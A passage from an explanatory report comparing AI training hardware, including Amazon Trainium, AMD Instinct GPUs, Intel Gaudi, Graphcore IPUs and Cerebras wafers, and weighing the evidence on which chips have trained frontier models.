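| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Largest scale-up group | 16 chips | 64 chips | 144 chips |

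Trainium3 is nearly twice as fast as Trainium2 in FP8 but about the same speed in BF16, so a developer that trains in BF16 would gain little arithmetic speed per chip from upgrading. Trainium3 also has about 70% more memory bandwidth, which helps most with inference and rollouts.

A GB200 is nearly four times as fast as a Trainium3 in BF16 and about twice as fast in FP8, but its memory bandwidth is only 1.6 times as high. Trainium3 can therefore read more than twice as much data from memory per BF16 operation as a GB200 can, so on paper it is better suited to inference and rollouts than to BF16 pretraining. Price also matters, because a developer can buy more of a slower chip if it is cheap enough. Anthropic's announcement quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as promising "significantly lower cost".

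Trainium2 chips connect directly to their neighbours in a torus, much like Google's chips, while Trainium3 uses switches. The switches make it easier for any chip in a group to send data to any other, which suits mixture-of-experts models.

On 1 December 2026, Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, a system that pairs Trainium3 with a second processor to generate output quickly. Despite its name, the system is for inference. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes it as based on SRAM, which is memory built into the processor. SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes up far more silicon for the same amount of data. So far Amazon has rented out Trainium only through its own cloud, but it plans to start selling Trainium3 to other companies in 2027.

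### Software for serving and software for research

*Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) attributes Trainium's stronger reputation for inference than for training largely to software. A company that serves a finished model runs the same operations billions of times, so it is worth having engineers spend weeks optimising each one by hand. Researchers developing the next model keep changing its architecture, so they need every new combination of operations to work without that preparation.

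Trainium's older software made such changes difficult. Most researchers write in PyTorch and are used to eager mode, in which the chip carries out each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so they can stop after any line and inspect the numbers. Trainium instead relied on PyTorch/XLA, an add-on that recorded operations without running them until it reached a marker in the code, then compiled them together as a graph. A bug could therefore show up far from the line that caused it, and a change to the model could mean waiting for the compiler again. The add-on also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for splitting a model across chips, so users had to rewrite their training code to use substitutes.

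Amazon's new software, TorchNeuron, runs PyTorch natively, in eager mode and with those standard tools. In principle, moving a program from an Nvidia GPU requires little more than changing the device name from "cuda" to "neuron". Chen and Patel's team at SemiAnalysis tried TorchNeuron on racks of Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and liked it, although they ran into a few bugs. They preferred Trainium's profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, to Nvidia's and AMD's. But they wrote that the software was far less mature than CUDA.

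TorchNeuron probably matters less to Anthropic than to Amazon's other customers. Chen and Patel say Amazon built it for everyone except engineers who write low-level code at frontier developers, and Anthropic employs such engineers. Anthropic could have trained large models on Trainium before TorchNeuron existed, though that would have taken more engineering time. TorchNeuron may help more with the small experiments that precede a large run, and these take up much of a research budget.

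### Does Trainium pretrain Claude?

Chen and Patel report that Anthropic runs production inference and reinforcement learning rollouts on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Anthropic says it trains Claude on Trainium but has not said which stages of training it means. It could mean only the rollouts, which are part of training in the broad sense. It is unclear whether Trainium chips also calculate the weight updates in pretraining or reinforcement learning, because Chen and Patel do not say that Anthropic uses Trainium only for the jobs they list.

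Spending provides some indirect evidence that Anthropic uses Trainium for more than serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 supplied roughly 45% of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. If less than a third of Anthropic's computing costs in the following six months went to serving customers, the Trainium chips could have been used for serving alone only if they cost at least 40% less than the others per unit of computing power. That is possible, since Trainium is cheap, but it is more likely that Anthropic used a good part of its Trainium fleet for research and development. This is consistent with Semafor's report that Anthropic used some Trainium2 chips for training runs in the evening.

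Even then, Trainium's work could have been mostly generating rollouts, which needs plenty of memory bandwidth and a stable model architecture, both of which suit Trainium. The evidence therefore supports Trainium's use in Claude's reinforcement learning but leaves its role in pretraining uncertain. Anthropic has not said which training stages use TPUs or Nvidia GPUs either. In late 2025, SemiAnalysis described Anthropic's TPUs as mainly for training, which makes them the most likely chips for large pretraining runs, but this is one firm's judgment.

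Anthropic may eventually add a fourth chip family. Sacra's profile cites a November 2026 report by The Information that Anthropic had a 15-person team working on custom chips. A team that small is unlikely to have produced a chip that trained any current model.

### Amazon's own models

Amazon disclosed more about its Nova models than Anthropic has about Claude. Its December 2024 technical report on the first generation, which includes Nova Pro, lists Trainium1 and Nvidia's A100 and H100 as the training chips. This is good evidence that Amazon trained on both Trainium and Nvidia hardware, but the report treats the models as a group and doesn't break down the work by chip. Trainium1 was by far the slowest of the three. Although Amazon designs Trainium, it still relied on Nvidia GPUs for its own models at that time.

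Amazon released a much larger model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token, and anyone can download its weights. Xie and colleagues call the design very conservative. Each layer has 256 experts, and eight of them process each token, along with one expert that all tokens share.

Amazon's hardware claims at Ergo's launch were about serving the model. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Ergo generates more than 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 and 2,200 on Trainium3SR. Those speeds don't show what hardware Ergo was trained on, which is best treated as unknown.

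Amazon could have trained Ergo on Trainium3. At 16 bytes per parameter, Ergo's weights, gradients and optimiser state would take 17.6 terabytes, and a group of 144 Trainium3 chips has 20.7 terabytes of memory. Amazon also has many Nvidia GPUs, and a mixture of chips like Nova's is just as plausible. Ergo ran on Trainium at launch, but that doesn't show that Amazon trained it there, because a company can train a model on one chip and serve it on another, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2.

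### Running one model on several kinds of chip

A developer that uses three chip families has to make the same weights behave the same way on all of them. Copying the weights is easy, but the surrounding software is difficult because each chip needs its own low-level code, compiler and way of dividing the model, and each of these can change the order and precision of the arithmetic.

The order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it adds 200, 0.25 and −200 in BF16. Between 128 and 256, BF16 can represent only whole numbers. If the chip adds 200 and 0.25 first, the sum rounds to 200, and subtracting 200 leaves 0. If it adds 200 and −200 first, the result is 0.25. If this result is a model's score for one possible next token and the runner-up scores 0.1, the order of addition determines which token scores highest. Every later token depends on which one the model chooses.

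Real chips reduce the problem by keeping running totals in 32 bits, but they usually round to 16 bits when they store a result or send it to another chip. They also group the additions differently. A Trainium grid adds up 128 products in one pass and an Ironwood grid adds up 256, and splitting a matrix over 64 chips produces different partial sums from splitting it over eight. These differences make exact agreement across chip families unrealistic, so engineers check that the probabilities from each version differ only slightly and run the same quality tests on every platform.

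Small differences can affect output even within one chip family. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model the same question 1,000 times, with settings that always choose the most probable token. It got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. The answers differed because the server grouped requests into batches of varying size, and the batch size changed the order in which numbers were added. After the researchers rewrote the code to use the same order every time, all 1,000 answers were identical.

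### The faults of August 2025

Anthropic's September 2025 account of three faults in Claude shows how much worse the differences can get when software goes wrong. The faults overlapped in August and early September. One was a routing fault, unrelated to arithmetic, that sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but it never affected more than 0.18% of requests through Amazon's cloud.

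The other two faults came from TPU servers. One was a faulty setting that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Claude put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English replies. The second was harder to find and came from a mismatch in number formats.

Claude calculated next-token probabilities in BF16, while the TPU's vector unit works in 32 bits. To save time, the XLA compiler ran some of the operations in 32 bits. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and occasionally the best token was dropped from the list. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it replaced the workaround with a proper fix, but the workaround had been hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain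 batch sizes and model configurations.

The bug could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools, because that changed how XLA compiled the program. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, although this slowed the model slightly. Its usual tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The mix of hardware also made the bug harder to diagnose, because users reported different symptoms at different rates depending on which servers had answered them.

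Anthropic described these as faults in serving, and its account doesn't suggest that they affected training. But if the same kind of bug occurred on a machine generating rollouts, the next model could be trained on corrupted text.

### Mismatch between rollouts and weight updates

Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to numerical differences than ordinary use is. When a model generates a rollout, it assigns a probability to every token. The training software then recalculates those probabilities and adjusts the weights as if the same model had produced the text. If the two sets of probabilities differ, the model is in effect being trained on text from a slightly different model.

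The differences between two platforms can add up over a long answer, especially if they are consistently in one direction. If every token's probability were 0.1% too high, the probability of a 10,000-token answer would be too high by a factor of about 22,000. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a discrepancy of around 10%.

*Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training* (Yao et al., 2025) found that this mismatch arises even when the weights are identical, because developers normally generate rollouts with one program and train with another. Yao and colleagues weighted each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, capped so that a few extreme ratios could not dominate the update, and training became more stable.

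*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi et al., 2025) traced much of the problem to BF16 itself. Switching to FP16, the standard 16-bit format, reduced the mismatch and made training more stable without any correction. FP16 rounds about eight times more finely than BF16, but its range is much narrower.

Both groups used GPUs, so neither measured the mismatch between, say, rollouts on Trainium and weight updates on TPUs. That mismatch would probably be larger, since the compilers and circuits differ as well as the programs. A correction like Yao and colleagues' should still work if the differences are modest. If Anthropic does divide reinforcement learning between chip families, it must have found some way to keep the mismatch small.

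## Can AMD GPUs train large language models?

Several groups have trained large language models on AMD GPUs, but no developer has said that it pretrained a frontier model on them. The best-documented AMD runs used far less computation than a frontier model requires, and AMD's first competitor to Nvidia's 72-GPU racks reached customers only in the second half of 2026.

### How AMD's GPUs compare with Nvidia's

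AMD sells its data-centre GPUs under the name Instinct. They are built much like Nvidia's and also support BF16 and FP8. The main differences are in memory, the links between chips and software.

Memory was AMD's clearest early advantage. The MI300X, introduced in 2023, has 192 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in Nvidia's H100, and reads it at 5.3 terabytes per second, according to *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025). With more memory per chip, a developer can split a model across fewer chips and send less data between them. Extra memory also helps with inference, and Meta used the MI300X to serve its Llama models. Nvidia has since increased its memory, to 278 usable gigabytes in the GB300. AMD's newest series, the MI450, has up to 432 gigabytes and 19.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to specifications Wccftech reported before launch.

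An MI300X server holds up to eight GPUs, as an H100 server does, but AMD connects them differently. Nvidia routes traffic through switches, so any two GPUs can exchange data at their full bandwidth, while AMD runs a separate link between every pair. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov et al., 2025) gives the bandwidth per GPU in a group of n as (n − 1) × 64 gigabytes per second. Each GPU gets 64 in a group of two, 192 in a group of four and 448 in a group of eight, whereas a GPU in an Nvidia server gets about 450 in a group of any size. Splitting a model across a whole server works well on either design, but splitting it across two GPUs is much slower on AMD's.

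A bigger gap opened when Nvidia moved to groups of 72 GPUs with the GB200. AMD's equivalent is Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) lists 31 terabytes of memory per rack, more than twice as much as a GB200 rack has, and a price of $5 million to $5.5 million, or about $70,000 to $76,000 per GPU. AMD puts the rack's speed at up to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in FP8, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). That is roughly 19,400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, nearly four times the GB200's peak if AMD's figure is also for dense arithmetic. But peak FP8 speed is a poor guide to training speed, and Nvidia's Rubin is closer in age to Helios than the GB200 is. In November 2026 AMD added the MI450X, a version with less memory that keeps the rack's throughput, according to Peddie's *AMD widens MI400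 family for Helios* (2026).

ROCm is AMD's counterpart to CUDA, the Nvidia software platform for which most machine-learning software was first written. Its lowest layer is HIP, a programming language close to CUDA's. Libraries for matrix multiplication and for communication between GPUs sit above HIP, and frameworks such as PyTorch sit above those libraries. A model written entirely in PyTorch may need few changes to run on AMD GPUs, but engineers have to port and retune any code they wrote by hand for Nvidia GPUs.

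### Early runs on public supercomputers

Much of the early evidence came from two supercomputers, Frontier in Tennessee and LUMI in Finland. Both use the MI250X, the predecessor of the MI300X. Governments bought these machines largely for scientific simulation, but AI researchers could apply for time on them.

In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model OLMo 7B twice, once on up to 1,024 AMD MI250X GPUs in the LUMI supercomputer and once on 216 Nvidia A100s. After 2 trillion tokens, the two versions performed almost identically on the institute's tests. A Finnish group used 512 of LUMI's GPUs to train Poro, a model with 34 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. That took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

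In 2023, researchers tested much larger models on the Frontier supercomputer, reaching 36% utilisation with 175 billion parameters and 32% with a trillion. The tests measured speed and did not produce finished models, but they showed that MI250X GPUs could run the software that splits a very large model across many GPUs.

### How Zyphra trained ZAYA1

In November 2025, Zyphra, an American AI company, published the fullest account of a training run on AMD hardware. It trained its model ZAYA1-base on MI300X GPUs in a cluster that IBM hosted. The network cards were also AMD's, but the servers had Intel processors.

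ZAYA1-base is a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters, of which 760 million are active for each token. Zyphra trained it on 12 trillion tokens in the main pretraining run, then trained it further on longer texts and on reasoning, including mathematics. By the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the main run took about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, or one seven-hundredth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B.

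The number of GPUs can be estimated from the batch size. In the first phase, each GPU could hold five sequences of 4,096 tokens at a time, and a full batch was 16 million tokens. If every GPU processed five sequences at once, at most about 780 GPUs could share the batch.

#### Fitting the layers to the chip

Before choosing the model's dimensions, the team timed matrix multiplications of many shapes on the MI300X. A GPU divides each multiplication into tiles and shares them among its processors, so dimensions that don't divide evenly leave some tiles partly empty, and small matrices leave some processors idle. The MI300X reached its top speed only when a single multiplication involved at least roughly 200 billion operations.

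Mixture-of-experts models often fall well short of that. ZAYA1 has 16 experts per layer and sends each token to one of them, so an expert receives about 256 tokens from a 4,096-token sequence. The expert's first matrix multiplication takes only about 4 billion operations. Zyphra's software groups the experts' multiplications to keep more of the chip busy. Zyphra also chose dimensions divisible by powers of two, up to 64, and tuned the code for the range of token counts each expert was likely to receive.

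The MI300X's memory simplified the rest of the design. The weights and gradients take about 33 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so every GPU could hold a full copy and still have most of its memory left for activations. Zyphra therefore used data parallelism throughout the main run and divided only the optimiser's data among the GPUs. An H100 could also have held the 33 gigabytes, but with far less room for activations.

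#### Network measurements and faults

Each GPU had its own 400-gigabit network card. Anthony and colleagues timed the operations that combine and distribute gradients, varying the amount of data and the number of GPUs. For small messages, most of the time was fixed overhead, such as starting the transfer. Very large messages used the full bandwidth but were harder to overlap with computation. The team therefore grouped gradients into messages just large enough to use the full bandwidth, and sent each one while the GPUs worked on the next part of the backward pass.

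Inside each server, the team's starting rule was to split work across all eight GPUs or not at all, because smaller groups get little bandwidth. It made an exception for sequences of 32,000 tokens, which it divided between two GPUs.

The faults were much like those in Meta's Llama run. Network links sometimes reset, which could stall training for one to three minutes, so the team lengthened the software's time limits to keep these pauses from crashing the run. About once a week, the loss jumped suddenly and the engineers restarted from a saved copy. They eventually traced the jumps to a single GPU that was silently corrupting data.

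Moving the software from Nvidia hardware took a "small amount of manual work", according to the paper. A basic version of Nvidia's Megatron software mostly ran without changes, but Nvidia's code for normalising each layer's values ran poorly on the MI300X, so the team wrote a replacement. It also wrote custom code for parts of Muon, the optimiser it used for most of the weights. Zyphra had help from AMD and specialists who could do this work, so a smaller team might find the move harder.

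#### How good the model was

The table gives Zyphra's test results for ZAYA1-base and four other models before instruction tuning, in per cent.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Science (GPQA) | Mathematics (MATH-hard) | Coding (MBPP+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZAYA1-base | 40.4 | 30.7 | 54.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 33.7 | 47.1 | 76.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.3 | 35.2 | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7 | 31.1 | 6.5 | 62.7 |
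| OLMoE 1B-7B | 19.7 | 26.3 | 4.7 | 29.1 |

ZAYA1-base did about as well as Qwen3-4B, which uses around five times as many parameters per token. ZAYA1-base's large lead in mathematics is probably due in good part to the mathematical and reasoning text in its training data. The paper says the model beats the 8-billion-parameter Llama model "across the board", but Llama scored slightly higher on GPQA, where neither did much better than guessing.

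These results show that a long run on MI300X GPUs can produce a competitive small model. They are better evidence of the quality of Zyphra's data and model design than of AMD's chips, since the same recipe on Nvidia GPUs might have given the same scores. Anthony and colleagues, several of whom work for AMD or IBM, call the hardware "production-ready for frontier-scale training". The run is weak evidence for that claim because it was small enough to avoid tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, which a frontier model would be hard to train without.

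Zyphra's *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (May 2026) describes a reasoning model that the company pretrained and fine-tuned on AMD hardware. The report leaves tests of much larger models, and of other ways to split models across GPUs, to future work.

### Agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

AMD has signed very large supply agreements with three frontier developers. All three begin with the MI450 generation.

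| Customer | Announced | Capacity | First chips | Start of first gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | MI450 series | Second half of 2026 |
| Meta | February 2026 | 6 gigawatts | Custom GPU based on the MI450 | Second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | MI455X | First half of 2027 |

OpenAI's agreement includes a warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, almost a tenth of the company, at one cent each. AMD says the first part vests with the first gigawatt and the rest as purchases grow to 6 gigawatts. Vesting also depends on AMD's share price, with a final target of $600, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*. At that price the full warrant would be worth $96 billion, so OpenAI could recover a good part of what it spends on the chips. Press reports described a similar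 warrant for Meta.

AMD has also promised to invest in two of its customers, up to $5 billion in Anthropic and $1 billion in Meta's October 2026 share sale. These terms give all three developers reasons to buy AMD hardware besides its suitability for training.

#### Training or inference

Anthropic's agreement has the clearest stated purpose. In AMD's announcement, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the company was optimising the new capacity "for training and serving Claude". AMD also said that Anthropic already uses the MI355X, an earlier Instinct GPU, but did not say what for. Tom's Hardware called this the first official confirmation that Claude workloads run on AMD hardware.

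OpenAI said only that its agreement with AMD was for "large-scale AI deployments", which could mean training or inference. Early press coverage described the first gigawatt as inference capacity.

Meta already uses Instinct GPUs in production for training, according to *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026). The claim comes from AMD, which does not name the models. They could be recommendation models, which Meta also runs on AMD GPUs. AMD says only that it will optimise the new chips for "Meta's workloads".

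AMD says in *AAI 2026* (2026) that it designed its Helios rack to train frontier models as well as run inference, though customers may use it differently.

#### What AMD had delivered

Helios was in full production by July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). On 3 November, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had begun shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online. Anthropic therefore had some racks running well before its first gigawatt was due to begin.

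Su did not say how many racks each customer had. A week earlier, AMD had said the systems at Meta were installed and being tested, but gave no date or number for the wider deployment (EconoTimes, *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems*, 2026).

Judging by AMD's revenue, deliveries were still small compared with the agreements. If each GPU uses 3 to 4 kilowatts, including networking and cooling, a gigawatt would power about 3,500 to 4,600 Helios racks. At Mujtaba's prices, those racks would cost $17 billion to $25 billion. AMD's entire data-centre business took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter, much of it from ordinary server processors, so the three customers together had almost certainly received less than a gigawatt by the end of September. Shipments were due to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, and deployments planned for 2027 come to roughly 3 gigawatts.

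### Have AMD GPUs pretrained a frontier model?

There is no public statement that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta has trained a large language model on AMD GPUs. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia GPUs, and its entire training fleet ran on Nvidia hardware in March 2026. Anthropic and Meta were using AMD GPUs before they had Helios, so either could have trained part of a model on AMD GPUs, but neither has named a model or stage of training that used them.

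Helios also probably came online too late to have trained any frontier model released by early December 2026. The first racks started running in the third quarter or soon after, and a developer would normally test a new system before using it for a pretraining run that lasts weeks or months. Generating reinforcement learning rollouts is an easier first use, because groups of racks can do it separately.

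## What became of Intel's Gaudi, Graphcore and Cerebras as training hardware?

No developer has publicly said that it trained a frontier model on any of these chips. Intel still sells Gaudi 3, but it designs its new accelerators for inference. Graphcore ran short of customers and became a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Cerebras has done much better, mainly since it began selling fast inference.

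### Intel's Gaudi

Intel paid about $2 billion for Habana Labs, the Israeli startup that designed Gaudi (Intel, 2019). Intel already owned another AI chip startup, Nervana, and stopped developing Nervana's training chip within two months of buying Habana.

Gaudi works much like a TPU, with large matrix units, programmable vector cores for other operations, and HBM beside the processor. Its most unusual feature is that Habana built Ethernet, the standard network technology of ordinary data centres, into the chip, so customers could connect Gaudi servers with switches from any manufacturer. Nvidia instead uses NVLink inside a server and separate network cards to reach other servers.

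Gaudi 3, from 2024, has 24 Ethernet ports that each carry 200 gigabits per second. In an eight-chip server, 21 of each chip's ports connect to the other seven chips and three connect to the rest of the cluster. Each chip can therefore send 525 gigabytes per second within the server and 75 outside it, slightly more than an H100 in both cases. But only three links connect any two chips, so splitting a matrix between just two of them is slow, as it is on AMD's MI300X.

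At Gaudi 2's launch, Intel (2022) advertised twice the throughput of Nvidia's A100, which was two years old by then. In MLPerf results from June 2023, 384 Gaudi 2 chips took 311 minutes to complete a test based on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. By November, Intel had added FP8 to its software, and the same number of chips took about 154 minutes. Nvidia had finished the test in 11 minutes with 3,584 of its newer H100s. That is about 59,000 chip-minutes for Gaudi 2 and 39,000 for the H100, so each Gaudi 2 did roughly two-thirds as much work per minute. The real gap was probably wider, because larger clusters like Nvidia's lose some efficiency.

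These were good results for a challenger, but the test covers only a small part of a full training run. There is much less evidence of finished models. Intel said in April 2024 that the Indian company Krutrim was pretraining a model on a Gaudi 2 cluster, but no leading developer announced anything similar.

Gaudi also sold poorly. Intel had hoped to sell $500 million of the chips in 2024, a tenth of what AMD expected from its own AI GPUs that year. Intel missed the target and blamed its software, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware's *Intel Gaudi*. On paper, Gaudi 3 had nearly twice the H100's BF16 speed. It was also cheap, and AI Magazine (2025) cites a projection of 92% better cost efficiency than Nvidia's H200.

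Intel's plans gave developers another reason to hesitate. Gwennap explains in *Intel Merges Habana With Xe GPUs* that software for Gaudi did not run on Intel's data-centre GPUs. Intel planned to merge the two lines in a GPU called Falcon Shores, so developers who tuned code for Gaudi 3 were tuning it for the last chip of its kind. Intel then cancelled Falcon Shores as a product. Fortune (2025) reported that Michelle Johnston Holthaus, one of Intel's two interim chief executives, said in January 2025 that it would become an internal test chip. Customers would have to wait for its successor, Jaguar Shores.

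Holthaus said Gaudi had taught Intel that "it's not enough to just deliver the silicon", according to TweakTown's *Intel kills off Falcon Shores AI chip*. Customers wanted a complete rack, such as Nvidia's NVL72. A year later, another Intel executive, Anil Nanduri, admitted, "We did not meet the needs of the frontier AI training market," according to CRN's *How Intel's AI Chip Strategy Is Coming Into Shape*. The article also quotes Dominic Daninger of Nor-Tech, which builds Intel systems, complaining that Intel tends to drop a product line after a year or two if it does not sell.

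In October 2026 Intel was still selling Gaudi 3 and supporting Gaudi 2, according to Peddie's *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (2026). Jaguar Shores remained a longer-term plan. Intel's next accelerator is an inference GPU called the D-series, formerly Crescent Island. It has up to 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in laptops, but reads it at only 1.5 terabytes per second, less than a fifth of a GB200's bandwidth. Its peak FP8 speed is 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* gives 17.5 × 10¹⁵ for one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. The D-series fits into ordinary air-cooled servers and uses 350 watts. It could be a sensible way to run large models cheaply, but it is not competitive for frontier training.

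### Graphcore's IPU

Graphcore, a British company, called its chip the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). Toon (2026) writes in *Graphcore Co-Founder and Executive Chair, Nigel Toon, steps down* that the company's founders wanted to fit as much memory as possible on the processor. The second-generation IPU, from 2020, spreads about 900 megabytes of SRAM over 1,472 small cores. Each core works on the data in its own share of the memory. The cores then wait for one another, exchange results and start the next round together.

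This arrangement avoids the usual wait for data from HBM. Graphcore gave the total memory bandwidth as 47.5 terabytes per second, about 30 times that of the first A100. The drawback is limited capacity, because SRAM normally needs six transistors for each bit. The first A100 had 40 gigabytes of HBM, about 44 times as much memory as an IPU. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank takes over AI processor designer Graphcore* notes that IPUs had no HBM.

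The table shows how many chips it takes to hold a model's training state at 16 bytes per parameter. Activations would add to these numbers.

| Model | Parameters | Training state | IPUs | GPUs with 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large (2018) | 340 million | 5.4 GB | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 24 GB | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 2.8 TB | 3,100 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 6.5 TB | 7,200 | 81 |

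When Graphcore was designing the chip, BERT counted as a large language model, and a handful of IPUs could hold it. OpenAI published GPT-3, about 500 times larger than BERT, a few weeks before Graphcore announced the chip.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, but each copy of the model needed only 128, so the GPUs could run 128 copies side by side and exchange relatively little data between them. The same number of IPUs would have room for only two copies, each spread over thousands of chips. The links between IPUs carried about 320 gigabytes per second, around 150 times less than the memory inside each one, so most of the benefit of on-chip memory disappears when the data a core needs is on another chip.

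As a partial remedy, each of Graphcore's four-chip machines could also hold about 450 gigabytes of ordinary server memory, which was enough for the optimiser state of a fairly large model but far slower than HBM. The language models that Graphcore showed running on IPUs were still small for the time. They included BERT and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, which developers could fine-tune on IPUs. In 2022 the company announced plans for a machine that would handle models of up to 500 trillion parameters, but it doesn't appear to have delivered one.

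Peddie, in *Graphcore's IPU doing well at SoftBank*, lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI among Graphcore's personal investors. Their own companies trained on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Research laboratories and drug companies used IPUs productively, but few large customers followed. Graphcore's revenue fell by 46% to $2.7 million in 2022, according to Evertiq, and Peddie gives its loss for the year as $205 million.

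SoftBank bought Graphcore in July 2024 for an estimated $500 million to $600 million. That was about a fifth of Graphcore's peak valuation and less than the $684 million investors had put in. SoftBank later added $457 million. It assigned Graphcore and Ampere, a server processor maker it owns, to develop a chip called Izanagi, which it hoped to install in Stargate data centres in 2026.

There is no public sign yet that Izanagi has reached a data centre. When Toon stepped down as executive chair in July 2026, he wrote that Graphcore had almost 1,000 employees and new offices in Texas and India, but he did not name a new chip. Harold (2026), in *Europe’s AI chip moment*, also reports renewed investment in the company. Graphcore is therefore larger than it was as an independent business, but it is unclear what it will sell and whether anyone will train models on its hardware.

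### Cerebras and its wafer-sized chip

Chipmakers normally print dozens of processors on a round silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras, an American company founded in 2015, makes one chip from most of the wafer. Its second-generation chip, the WSE-2, is a square about 21.5 centimetres on each side, with 850,000 small cores and 40 gigabytes of SRAM. Every wafer has some defects, so the design includes spare cores and routes data around the broken ones.

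The WSE-2 can read its memory at 20,000 terabytes per second, roughly 10,000 times the bandwidth of an A100, but that memory holds only 40 gigabytes. The wafer has the area of about 57 H100 processors, which together come with more than 4,500 gigabytes of HBM. At 16 bytes per parameter, one wafer could hold the training state of a model with only 2.5 billion parameters.

#### Weight streaming

Cerebras got around this limit with weight streaming, which stores the weights and optimiser state in a separate memory unit and keeps the activations on the wafer. During the forward pass, the memory unit sends the weights to the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer multiplies the activations by each layer's weights, then discards those weights before receiving the next layer's. During the backward pass, the unit sends the weights again in reverse layer order, and the wafer returns each layer's gradients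 to the unit, which updates the weights.

The size of the model then depends on the external memory, which is comparatively cheap. Adding wafers is also simple, because the network sends the same weights to all of them and adds up their gradients on the way back. Each wafer processes its own share of the batch, and developers don't need tensor or pipeline parallelism, which take a lot of work to set up on GPUs.

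The weak point is the connection to the memory unit. A WSE-2 system receives about 150 gigabytes per second, so sending it the 350 gigabytes of 16-bit weights in a model the size of GPT-3 takes 2.3 seconds per pass. That is acceptable if the wafer has enough tokens to process for longer than the transfer takes. When more wafers share the batch, each has less to calculate, but the transfer takes just as long. Beyond some number, the wafers would spend much of their time waiting unless the developer also enlarged the batch.

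#### Cerebras-GPT and Jais

In March 2023 Cerebras released Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven open models trained on 16 of its systems. The largest has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 257 billion tokens. At the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/1,900 of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Cerebras built the Jais models with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and the city's university for artificial intelligence, to provide a strong model for Arabic as well as English. The first Jais, from August 2023, had 13 billion parameters. Versions trained from scratch in 2024 had up to 30 billion parameters and used up to 1.6 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the computation for Llama 3.1 405B. A 70-billion-parameter version from that year was based on Meta's Llama 2, so only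 the later part of its training ran on Cerebras hardware. Jais 2, from December 2025, includes a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on Cerebras systems. At that size, each trillion training tokens takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly a ninetieth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B.

In December 2024, Cerebras and Sandia National Laboratories showed that a single Cerebras system could begin training a model with a trillion parameters. The demonstration is good evidence that weight streaming removes the limit on model size, but it is little evidence of speed, because one system would take impractically long to finish the training.

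G42 was also Cerebras's main customer and supplied 83% of its revenue in 2023. In October 2025, Cerebras withdrew its first planned stock market listing, partly because of regulatory scrutiny and concern about this dependence, according to Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip*.

#### The turn to inference

Cerebras sold only hardware in 2023. It started an inference service in 2024, and Sacra estimates that inference brought in about 30% of its revenue in 2025.

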